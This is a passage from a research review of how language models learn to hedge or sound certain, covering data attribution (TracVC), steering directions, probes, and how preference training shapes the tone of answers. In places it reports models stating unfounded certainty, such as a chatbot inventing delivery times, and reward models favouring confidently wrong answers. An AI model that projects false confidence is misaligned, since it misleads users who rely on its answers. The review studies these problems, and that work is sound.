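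$$\ell(x;\, w - \eta\nabla\ell(d)) \;\approx\; \ell(x;\, w) - \eta\,\nabla\ell(d)\cdot\nabla\ell(x)$$

where η is the size of the step. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, the loss on x falls, and the model becomes more likely to write x. If they are at right angles, the step has almost no effect on x.

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) applied this idea to stated confidence in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*. In their method, TracVC, they first ask a model a factual question and tell it to give only the answer. In a second prompt, they ask for the probability that the answer is correct, as a number between 0.0 and 1.0.

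The method then searches the training data for two sets of ten documents. The "content" set shares words with the question and answer, and the "confidence" set shares words with the request for a probability and the model's reply. For the question "What genre is Foxy Brown?", a content document might be about the singer, while a confidence document might contain the word "confidence". The search uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

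For each of the 20 documents, TracVC calculates the cosine similarity between the document's gradient and the gradient of the whole exchange. This is the dot product of the two gradients divided by the product of their lengths, which prevents documents with very large gradients from dominating. To save computation, the researchers used only the gradient for the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network.

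Finally, the method compares every content document with every confidence document, which gives 100 pairs per question. The content-over-confidence ratio is the number of pairs in which the content document scored higher, divided by the number in which the confidence document did. A ratio of 1 means neither set was more influential overall.

### Content or confidence?

Xia and colleagues ran TracVC on three instruction-tuned OLMo models, using 4,817 questions from five question sets. They calculated the ratio separately for pretraining and post-training documents. The percentages in brackets are the same ratios expressed as the share of pairs the content document won.

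| Model | Pretraining documents | Post-training documents |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 (43%) | 0.80 (44%) |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 (53%) | 1.72 (63%) |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 (53%) | 1.22 (55%) |

On all five question sets, documents that resembled the confidence exchange were more influential for OLMo2-13B than documents about the question. The researchers suggest that this model may imitate the language of certainty without basing it on relevant content. For the two smaller models, documents about the question were slightly more influential in the pretraining data and more clearly so in the post-training data, especially for OLMo2-7B.

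Other ways of summarising the same scores give different answers. When the researchers looked only at the most influential document for each question, more than half of these documents came from the pretraining confidence set for both OLMo2-13B and OLMo-7B, although OLMo-7B's ratio is above 1. When they averaged the scores within each set, content documents had the higher average for OLMo2-13B, although its ratio is below 1. They prefer the ratio because a few extreme scores affect it less. That is reasonable, but the conclusion is fragile because it depends so much on the choice of summary.

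The researchers also conclude that larger models are not more grounded in content, and suggest that extra capacity could make a model more sensitive to superficial patterns. Only one of the models had 13 billion parameters, and it differed from OLMo2-7B in training as well as size. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on these models, the 13B model trained on 5.6 trillion tokens and the 7B model on 4.05 trillion. The developers also averaged four versions of the 13B model to make the final base model, but only three versions of the 7B model.

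The ratio also may not measure confidence at all. The gradient for the exchange covers the question, the answer, the request for a probability and the probability itself, which is only a few tokens long. When Xia and colleagues left out the probability, the pretraining ratios hardly changed, at 0.74, 1.15 and 1.11. They interpret this as a sign that the method is robust, but the method is supposed to explain the stated probability. If removing that probability makes so little difference, the ratio probably depends mostly on the rest of the exchange.

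Even if the ratio did capture stated confidence, it would only capture confidence expressed as a number, which the prompt required. A search for words like "probability" and "0.0" could easily turn up statistics exercises, which have little in common with a forum user's "pretty sure" or an encyclopedia's plain assertion. The documents that affect the numbers a model gives could be quite different from the ones that affect its everyday tone.

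### Does post-training change the ratio?

Xia and colleagues also compared versions of each model saved after supervised finetuning, after preference tuning and after reinforcement learning. One of the models was Meta's Llama 3.1 base model, which the Allen Institute for AI had post-trained on public data. The later stages raised the ratio for OLMo-7B and the Llama model but not for the two OLMo 2 models. They generally did not move a model's ratio across 1, which the researchers take as a hint that pretraining determines whether the ratio is above or below 1.

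The comparison can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of supervised finetuning, because the earliest version tested of each model had already been finetuned. It also used only post-training documents. If finetuning had moved OLMo2-13B from above 1 to below 1, the later versions would look the same. Running the test on the base models, which are public, would help settle this.

### Documents the model may never have seen

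To search the pretraining data, TracVC used an existing index of Dolma 1.7, the open collection that includes Reddit. Xia and colleagues list Dolma 1.7 as the pretraining data for all three OLMo models, but this is mostly wrong for the OLMo 2 models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports a pretraining mixture of 3.90 trillion tokens, of which 3.71 trillion are web pages from a different collection, DCLM-Baseline. Academic papers, mathematical text and Wikipedia from Dolma make up about 107 billion tokens, or less than 3% of the mixture.

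Dolma and the OLMo 2 mixture probably share many web pages, since both draw on crawls of the public web. But the OLMo 2 mixture has no separate Reddit source. *OLMoE* (2024), the paper on an earlier model trained on the same mixture, reports that adding Reddit brought no consistent improvement. TracVC could therefore identify a Reddit thread from Dolma as influential for OLMo2-13B even if the model never trained on it.

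A gradient score for an unseen document estimates what effect training on that document would have, but it can't show where the model's behaviour came from. The problem is smaller for OLMo-7B, since earlier OLMo models did train on Dolma. It doesn't affect the post-training results, which used an index of each model's own data. OLMo2-13B's ratio was below 1 in those results too, so the mismatch is probably not the only reason for its low score.

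Olmo 3 would allow a better match, because Ettinger and colleagues describe reconstructions of its training data that include every document that contributed at least one token to the training run. A researcher could search those documents, sort the results with a genre classifier like the one Wettig and colleagues built, and check whether encyclopedic pages or forum pages have more influence on a hedge. Xia and colleagues did not label their documents by genre, so their results can't show which has more influence, even for OLMo-7B.

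### How well gradients find the right documents

Tracing methods are hard to check because nobody knows which documents caused an answer. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) solved this by finetuning a model on invented facts, such as a new programming function that always returns the same value. Only the documents they wrote could have taught the model these facts. They measured what share of the right documents each tracing method ranked at the top.

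On the function task, plain gradient similarity, the closest method to TracVC's, found less than 35% of the right documents. More elaborate methods did better when each fact appeared in a single document, but worse as the number of documents per fact rose. TRAK, one of these methods, fell from about 90% to below 10% when the number went from 1 to 50. Adding irrelevant documents that copied the question's format made TRAK fail almost completely. TracVC could face a similar problem, because it selects its confidence documents for their resemblance to the prompt.

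Yu and colleagues found that the useful evidence usually sits in a few tokens, and averaging over a whole document drowns it out. The standard loss makes this worse. For a token that the model predicts with probability p, they show that

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} = (1-p)\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{nlo}}$$

If a model already gives a token a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is only a hundredth of the gradient of an alternative called negative log-odds. Switching to negative log-odds and keeping only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents found from 1% to 100% in one of the hardest settings.

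This especially concerns research on tone. A hedge is often one or two words in a long document, and a stock phrase like "it is likely that" is easy to predict once it has begun. A method that averages the usual gradient over the whole document will probably give such phrases very little weight. However, the experiments traced facts with one-token answers, so it is unknown how much the alternative would help with hedges.

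Word search did well in the same tests because the invented functions had unique names that appeared in both the questions and the right documents. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for tracing methods, broke that overlap by consistently changing the labels in the training data. Gradient-based and related methods then beat BM25, a word-search method. Hedges such as "perhaps" appear in an enormous number of documents, so word search is unlikely to find the documents that matter most for a model's tone.

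TracVC uses word search to choose candidate documents and gradients to rank them, which works best if the two methods roughly agree on which documents matter. In a later study, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), two of the researchers behind TracVC, compared 12 tracing methods on 35 finetuned models and found little agreement between word-based and gradient methods. Scores from a word-based method predicted which of two documents a gradient method would rank higher with at most 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Schoenegger and Roth advise against using one type of method to select documents for another.

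The same study has a more encouraging result for research on tone. Schoenegger and Roth read the documents that each method treated as similar and found that BM25 often grouped them by repeated prompt templates. Gradients and internal activations often grouped safety refusals, statements that information was missing, and answers about the model's knowledge cutoff, even when the topics were unrelated. Gradients and activations may thus detect a shared way of responding, such as admitting a limit, as well as a shared subject. The researchers made only 60 such comparisons by hand and did not look at hedging.

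## Whether wording and knowledge are learned separately

If the mix of genres sets a model's tone, we should be able to change how certain the model sounds without changing what it has learned. Researchers have tested this by teaching models the same claims through different documents, looking for hedging inside the network, and comparing hedges with errors. The results suggest that wording and knowledge are partly independent. Models hedge more when they are wrong, but most of their wrong answers contain no hedge.

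### Learning a claim from different documents

A model can learn a claim in one register and use it in another. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, an instruction-tuned model from Meta. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Another language model wrote 40,000 documents supporting the claim, in forms such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and finetuned Llama on the mixture by next-word prediction, as in pretraining.

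They repeated this for 24 false facts and tested each one in settings unlike the documents, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The finetuned models usually gave answers consistent with the false fact. Most continued to do so even when the prompt warned that they had learned something false, or when another model argued against it for four turns. They were less consistent under these challenges when the claim contradicted basic science, such as an inverse cube law of gravity.

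To vary how authoritative the documents seemed, the researchers had them cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all. The model learned the false facts about equally well from each version. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered some scores. The cause is unclear because the drop was clearest on a test that itself used highly technical language, and the rewriting had also made many documents more generic.

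Naming a respected institution is a kind of evidential marker, so this result suggests that a model can learn a claim largely regardless of who vouches for it. But the researchers did not compare hedged documents with unhedged ones. In another experiment, they took documents that supported the false fact only vaguely and revised them to support it more directly, which improved learning substantially. If hedges make a document less direct, they could weaken learning as well as change the tone.

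### Learning which sources to use

Models can learn to make less use of an unreliable source. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) finetuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on made-up aliases for famous people. One document might define "xyz" as Cleopatra, and another might ask what xyz did and give the answer "Queen". Each definition began with one of two random strings that served as source labels. Definitions with one label always agreed with the answers in the other documents, and definitions with the other label never did.

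The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with the same two labels, but without any questions. The model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable label. The difference was small but consistent across 20 repetitions, and it was greater in larger models. The effect also appeared when the definitions included the phrase "According to many texts", which is closer to how real writers attribute claims.

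The model predicted the text of both kinds of definition about equally well, but it used the reliable ones more when answering questions. Learning to reproduce a sentence is therefore separate from learning to use the information in it. A model could in principle also learn to use hedged claims less, if those in its training data were less useful for predicting other text.

A model would probably learn this lesson less clearly from pretraining. In the experiment, the unreliable label always came with a misleading definition, whereas many hedged claims are true. The effect shrank when the researchers made the labels less consistent. Even with consistent labels, the model still learned something from the unreliable definitions, which made it slightly less accurate than having no definition at all. On one test, definitions with a new label worked better than those with the reliable one, and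 the researchers could not explain why.

### Learning from lists and from varied documents

The form of a text can also affect how much a model learns from it. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent events and describe each one in a news article, a social media feed, an encyclopedia entry, a corporate document and a blog post. They then trained base models on 5% fictional text and 95% ordinary web text, and asked the models questions about the events.

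Structured lists of facts improved the models' answers the least, even though they state the facts most directly, and the varied documents worked better. Form was not the only difference, because there was less list text, so the models saw each list more often in the same amount of training. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also warn that some of the improvement may have come from learning what the fictional data were generally like rather than from learning individual facts.

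In a related result, Slocum and colleagues found that varying the documents made little difference when they asked the model directly about a false fact, but greatly improved its ability to apply the fact elsewhere. A developer who changes the mix of genres to adjust a model's tone may therefore also change how well the model can use what it learns.

### What finetuning can show about pretraining

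These experiments show what next-word prediction can do, but pretraining presents claims differently. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on thousands of documents that all agreed on one claim. In pretraining data, an obscure claim may appear only a few times, and some of the documents may contradict each other. Llama had also already been post-trained, and the researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights. If it stated the false baking temperature plainly, the plain tone could be the one it already had as an assistant.

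None of the three studies measured how often the trained models hedged. A direct test would train one base model on hedged descriptions of invented events and another on unhedged descriptions of the same events, then measure how accurate each model's answers are and how often they contain hedges. The five genres in *FictionalQA* would be a convenient starting point.

### Information that the answer does not use

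Researchers can also look for knowledge and wording inside the network. They often use a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations fitted to predict something, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain that information, whether or not the model uses it in its answers.

*Represented but misread* (2026) compared probes with models' answers for several kinds of statement, including negated ones. In the OLMo 2 base model, a probe separated true negated statements from false ones perfectly, but the model's answers separated them only weakly, with a d′ of 0.80. This measure is the distance between the two groups in standard deviations, so zero means no separation. In another base model, Apertus, the answers had a d′ of −0.88, which means they tended to rank false negated statements above true ones. Post-training corrected both problems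 but hardly changed the answers about a range of other facts, where the models were limited by what they had learned.

A base model can thus contain the information needed for a correct answer and still answer badly. The study examined judgments of truth, not hedges, but a similar gap could explain why a model sounds certain when its activations indicate doubt.

### A direction for verbal uncertainty

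Hedging seems to have its own representation. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define verbal uncertainty by its effect on a listener:

$$\mathrm{VU}(U \mid C) = 1 - \Pr(P \mid U, C)$$

U is the answer, C is the question, and P is the claim that the answer makes. If "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" leaves a listener 40% sure that Bournemouth is right, the answer's verbal uncertainty is 0.6. In practice, a language model assigned the scores.

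They compared this with semantic uncertainty, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. They grouped the sampled answers by meaning and calculated the entropy

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

where p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. Ten answers that all mean "Bournemouth" give an entropy of zero. Five for Bournemouth and five for Reading give 0.69.

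To find the direction for verbal uncertainty, the researchers collected questions that a model had answered with a lot of hedging and questions that it had answered with very little. They recorded the activations at the last token of each question, before the model had written any of its answer, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_u|}\sum_{x \in D_u} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x \in D_c} h(x)$$

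Here D_u is the set of questions with uncertain answers, D_c is the set with certain answers, and h(x) is the list of activations for question x. The researchers computed a direction this way at every layer and scaled it to length 1. In the middle and later layers, the directions from three sets of trivia questions were very similar.

Adding a multiple of r to the activations made the models' answers sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. This shows that the direction affects wording and isn't only correlated with it. However, the researchers collected the answers using a prompt designed to elicit uncertainty. The direction may therefore capture how a model hedges on request, which may not be what sets its tone when it isn't asked to hedge.

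### How closely the two kinds of uncertainty agree

Verbal and semantic uncertainty were only moderately correlated, with coefficients from 0.05 to 0.71 depending on the model and the questions. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA but only 0.05 on PopQA, whose questions the model often refused to answer.

Refusals probably explain part of that low figure. A model that replies "I don't know" every time sounds very uncertain, but all its replies mean the same thing, so its semantic entropy is low. Ji and colleagues regard this as an artefact of the measure, because refusing is appropriate when the model doesn't know the answer. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 43% of the PopQA questions, while the 70-billion-parameter version refused 14% and had a correlation of 0.59.

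The researchers used both kinds of uncertainty to detect hallucinations, which they defined as wrong answers other than refusals. Adding verbal uncertainty barely raised the AUROC for the smaller Llama model on TriviaQA, from 0.792 to 0.797. It helped more for Qwen2.5 on PopQA, where the AUROC rose from 0.534 to 0.754, although verbal uncertainty alone scored 0.757. Part of the benefit may come from the definition of hallucination. Because refusals never count as hallucinations, a signal that predicts refusals will improve the score even if it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

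### Steering towards more doubt

Ji and colleagues also tried to make the models' wording match their semantic uncertainty. When their detector predicted a hallucination, they added the uncertainty direction in proportion to the gap between the two measures. They only ever added doubt, so the method could not correct a model that hedged too much. The table gives averages over the three question sets:

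| Model | Confident wrong answers, before | Confident wrong answers, after | All wrong answers, after | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% | 22.3% | 25.7% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% | 29.1% | 35.4% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% | 34.6% | 43.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% | 23.5% | 27.0% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

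Confident wrong answers fell by a fifth to two fifths, while correct answers fell by at most about two percentage points. This is good evidence that wording can change a lot with little effect on accuracy.

The steering direction seems to control something broader than the choice between "it is" and "it may be", including whether the model answers at all. Before steering, nearly all wrong answers were confident, because the models rarely hedged without refusing altogether. Steering reduced confident wrong answers by 10.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Hedged wrong answers accounted for only 3.4 of those points, and most of the rest probably became refusals. For Qwen2.5, hedged wrong answers accounted for more than half of the reduction.

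A control experiment makes the effect look smaller. Steering Llama 3.1 8B with random directions of similar strength cut confident wrong answers on TriviaQA from 23.3% to 20.1%. The uncertainty direction cut them to 19.0%, so most of the improvement there did not depend on which direction was used. On the other two question sets, random directions achieved less than half of the uncertainty direction's reduction.

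### Directions for accuracy and for stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for a similar separation in models that state their confidence as a number. They studied base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One probe predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly across 50 attempts, and another predicted the confidence it would state. In the Qwen base model, both probes worked fairly well, explaining 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

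The two probes pointed in almost unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The researchers also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity and found them about as far apart as random sets.

Right angles do not make two quantities statistically independent. On a graph of people's height and weight, the axes are at right angles, but taller people still tend to weigh more. For two probes with weights w₁ and w₂, the covariance of their predictions is

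$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_1 \cdot h,\; w_2 \cdot h) = w_1^{\top}\,\Sigma\,w_2$$

where Σ describes how the activations vary together. This can be far from zero even when w₁ and w₂ are at right angles. The two probes also used activations from different prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other only for a confidence rating, which could have pushed them further apart. The result shows that a model can represent accuracy and stated confidence in different ways, but not that the two are unrelated.

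The results also depended on whether the model had to solve the problem in the same prompt. When it only rated its confidence, the direction towards higher confidence was partly aligned with the direction towards higher accuracy, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it did both, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar suggest that signs of effort in the activations may raise confidence on hard problems, but they did not test this explanation.

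Using the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer each confidence rating improved calibration considerably. On mathematics problems, the Mistral base model's ECE fell from 35.1% to 3.3%. The information needed for a better rating was therefore available before the model began its answer, but extracting it required a separately trained probe.

The direction for stated confidence was present before instruction tuning. The researchers extracted it from each base model and used it to steer the tuned version. The tuned Llama model's average stated confidence was 11.4% under the strongest downward steering and 95.8% under the strongest upward steering. This suggests that pretraining contributes to how a model expresses confidence, at least in numbers. The result doesn't show which genres are involved, and verbal hedges, such as "pretty sure" in a forum post, may depend on a different mechanism.

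### Internal confidence can affect behaviour

Models can use internal confidence to decide whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability of each chosen answer. They then asked the questions again with an option to abstain and a warning that some might have no correct answer. The model abstained 56.6% of the time. An increase of 0.1 in its earlier confidence reduced the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

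To test whether confidence affects abstention, they steered the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, towards lower or higher confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest towards high confidence. The prompt encouraged caution, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the models would decline to answer in ordinary use.

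Kumaran and colleagues also asked four models to choose a confidence phrase from a scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These choices were worse than answer probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities. The researchers conclude that each measure captures only part of a richer internal representation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) also supports this view. According to Miao and Ungar, it found that a model stores a confidence signal near its answer, retrieves it later, and draws on more than the probabilities of the answer's words.

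### Hedges on right and wrong answers

Sadi and colleagues found that the models they tested hedged wrong answers more than twice as often as right ones, a difference far too large to be chance. If hedging were fully independent of knowledge, the models would have hedged both equally often.

The hedges still helped readers only a little. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. About 44% of all attempted answers were wrong, so a reader who ignored every hedged answer would have reduced the error rate by only about four percentage points. The share of wrong answers with no hedge was 75.3% overall and ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super, a model from Nvidia.

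These figures somewhat overstate how certain the models sounded. The raters put "likely" and "generally" in the same category as plain assertions ("qualified"), so some of the 75.3% contained a weak hedge. The study doesn't report how many.

Removing a key detail from a question made the models err more often, but it did not clearly make them hedge more when they were wrong. They hedged 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They often asked for the missing information, but when they answered anyway, they pointed out the gap or stated an assumption about it in only 27 of 471 answers (5.7%).

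### Whether each hedge has a stable meaning

A model could use "perhaps" differently from people and still use it consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 11 sets of questions. They estimated the internal confidence behind each sentence by sampling more answers and measuring what share did not contradict it. The value for a marker E, such as "I think", is the average over the S sentences that contain it:

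$$\mathrm{MIC}_E = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s \,\ni\, E} \mathrm{conf}(s)$$

If a model uses "I think" in three sentences with internal confidence 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the value for "I think" is 0.6. The researchers treated the absence of any hedge as another marker.

Within one set of questions, these averages predicted the internal confidence of new sentences with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. The error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29 on a different set of questions. The markers also had similar values. Within a set of questions, their standard deviation was typically 8% to 29% of their mean, so moving from "perhaps" to "probably" might indicate only a small change in the model's confidence.

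The models seemed to rank the markers fairly consistently from one set of questions to another. But much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging, as a comparison of rank correlations for five models shows:

| Model | All markers | Unhedged sentences left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
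| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |

For most of these models, whether the model hedged was more informative than which hedge it used. Larger models used markers more consistently, but they did not distinguish more clearly between markers for different levels of confidence.

Liu and Cohan's prompt told the models to use a marker when they were uncertain, so the study tested whether they could express uncertainty, not how they sound by default. Even with this instruction, the models did not develop a reliable scale. Sadi and colleagues did not ask for hedges, so their results are a better guide to what users see.

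Instruction tuning can also move the calibration of internal and expressed confidence in opposite directions. In tests by Terranova and colleagues, tuning that improved the calibration of stated confidence worsened the calibration of answer probabilities and repeated samples. If these signals all came from a single source, one would expect them to change together.

### Why the link is only partial

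A model that copied people's hedges topic by topic would hedge more of its wrong answers even if it did not assess its own knowledge, as in the example of the poorly recorded medieval battle. Liu and Cohan's results are consistent with this explanation. In most of their models, markers accompanied higher internal confidence on question sets where the model was more accurate, so the markers' meaning depended partly on the difficulty of the task.

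Sadi and colleagues' paired questions partly control for the topic, because both questions in a pair have the same subject and answer. Their figures imply that the models hedged about 14% of their answers to complete questions and 22% of their answers to incomplete ones, counting right and wrong answers together. This suggests that hedging depends on more than the subject. However, an incomplete question such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" also reads oddly, and the odd wording might prompt the hedge.

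The evidence that wording and knowledge are not fully independent is clearer than the evidence about how they are connected. Researchers can use steering to change a model's wording with little loss of accuracy, and developers can train models to hedge more faithfully, but neither fact shows that a model originally learned wording and knowledge from different text. From the phrase "perhaps 2,000 men" in an account of a battle, a model can learn about both the battle and how historians write, and it could still represent the two separately.

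To find out whether a model's knowledge and its hedging develop separately, researchers would have to measure both throughout pretraining. The Classical Chinese model is a small example. It became better at distinguishing real from invented history without hedging more on unfamiliar questions. Repeating that test on the saved checkpoints of a larger open model, using the same questions to measure knowledge and hedging, would give a much clearer answer.

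## How preference training changes expressed certainty

The main rival to the genre explanation is that models learn to sound certain after pretraining, when developers train them to give answers that people like. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) states this view strongly. For example, a chatbot with no shipping data may still tell a customer that a parcel will arrive in three to five business days. DeVilling attributes such answers to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters reward complete, fluent answers and mark down admissions of ignorance. The essay gives examples but no measurements, and it doesn't compare assistants with base models, which might sound just as certain.

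### From people's choices to a model's tone

In classic RLHF, people first compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model fitted to these choices gives each answer y to a prompt x a single score, R(x, y). Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, write the usual loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln \sigma\bigl(R(x, y_c) - R(x, y_r)\bigr)\bigr]$$

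where y_c is the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that people choose y_c. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The formula contains no term for tone or truth. But if hedged answers lose more often than they win, for whatever reason, the reward model can reduce its loss by giving hedges lower scores.

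Reinforcement learning then trains the language model towards high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. With that penalty, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here π is the probability the model gives to an answer, and β is the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the language model on the pairs of answers without a separate reward model, but is designed to reach the same result.

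In the invented mixture of encyclopedic, forum and academic text, the model hedged 12.5% of claims when the prompt gave no clue to genre. If a plain assertion scores one point more than a hedged one and β is 0.5, the odds of a hedge fall by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The hedging rate then drops from 12.5% to 1.9%, and after a forum-like question it drops from 22.75% to 3.8%. A modest but consistent preference could therefore remove most of the hedging that a model learned in pretraining.

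### Hedges and boosters before and after RLHF

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues gave nine chat models 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When the prompt contained only the question, about 5% of answers had any marker of certainty. The researchers then tried 48 instructions that asked the models to express their certainty, explain their reasoning, or both. With these, 20% of answers contained boosters (words that signal confidence) and 14% contained hedges (words that signal doubt). Of the answers with boosters, 47% were wrong.

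To find the source of this pattern, they gave the same prompts to models from earlier stages of training. They compared a base GPT-3 model with an instruction-tuned version and a version trained with RLHF, and compared base Llama 2 models with the finished chat models. The base and instruction-tuned models used more hedges than boosters, and the preference-trained models did the reverse.

This is good evidence that something in post-training changes the balance between hedges and boosters. The evidence that RLHF is responsible is weaker, because only the GPT-3 comparison separates RLHF from instruction tuning, and OpenAI did not publish the training data for those versions.

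The result also concerns which markers the models used when a prompt encouraged them, so it doesn't show that base models hedge often. In the Classical Chinese study, GPT-2, which had no post-training, hedged in only about 3% to 6% of its continuations. Plain assertion could therefore be the default before RLHF, even if RLHF makes hedges rarer still.

### What reward models and annotators prefer

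Zhou and colleagues next tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project, using questions about capital cities and 30 common ways of opening an answer. Plain assertions scored 4.03 on average, boosters 0.82 and hedges −1.86. If a plain answer and a hedged answer had these average scores, the reward model would predict that people choose the plain one 99.7% of the time.

The order of the scores fits both earlier results. A booster lowers the model's score less than a hedge does when a prompt asks for a marker, and the model scores best by using neither when the prompt doesn't ask for one.

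The people whose choices trained the reward model were much less one-sided. They were somewhat biased against hedges but did not favour boosters. In four datasets of compared answers, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, while boosters appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones. In a pair-by-pair comparison, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

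The reward model may have exaggerated this bias, but the two tests also differ. The texts in the datasets vary in many ways besides hedging, whereas short replies about a capital city vary almost only in the marker. Writers and models also tend to hedge when they know less, so the dataset counts can't show whether annotators rejected hedged texts because of the hedges or because they were worse answers.

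Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided this problem by keeping the answer the same and changing only the opening, which was either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They tested five reward models, including the OpenAssistant one and the model that then led a public ranking. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated bluntly than when it was hedged. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it by 22.6% on average.

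The extra words in the hedged version probably don't explain the penalty. In a separate test with mathematics problems, the OpenAssistant model gave higher scores to long answers and several of the newer models gave them lower scores, but all five models penalised hedges.

Human raters also respond to tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively and hid the instruction from the raters. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. The researchers also checked a sample of answers carefully and found that raters missed more factual errors when the answer was assertive. Raters reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that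 could be wrong.

This can be consistent with the finding that annotators don't favour boosters, because assertiveness is a rating of the whole text, and readers take plain assertions as confident. Both results would make sense if raters dislike hesitation but see no need for added emphasis. The correlation also doesn't establish the direction of cause, as Hosking and colleagues acknowledge, since good answers may come across as more assertive.

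### Confidence stated as a number

Leng and colleagues compared two models with their own versions from before preference training. One model was trained using reinforcement learning with a reward model, and the other using DPO. The researchers asked each version to rate, from 0 to 10, its confidence in answers to common-sense questions. The earlier versions gave a range of ratings, while the preference-trained versions mostly gave ratings near 10.

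The researchers then looked for a cause in the reward scores. They took answers that people had chosen or rejected and made two copies of each, one with a high confidence rating (7 to 10) and one with a low rating (0 to 3). The copy with the higher rating usually scored better, whether people had chosen or rejected the answer. A model trained on such scores could raise its reward by always claiming to be sure.

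Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other preference-trained models for the probability that an answer was right. Most of the models' developers did not release token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them from ten sampled answers. On one set of trivia questions, the stated probabilities were better calibrated than the sampled ones, with a calibration error (ECE) of 0.068 versus 0.140 for ChatGPT and 0.024 versus 0.078 for GPT-4. Letting ChatGPT choose from a list of phrases such as "Almost certain" worked about as well as asking for a number. The advantage over sampling was less consistent for the chat version of Llama 2.

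The two findings are compatible because Leng and colleagues compared one measure before and after preference training, while Tian and colleagues compared two measures afterwards. An invented model that answers 60% of questions correctly, both before and after training, could show both patterns:

| | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 65% | 75% |
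| Average probability of its answer | 62% | 90% |

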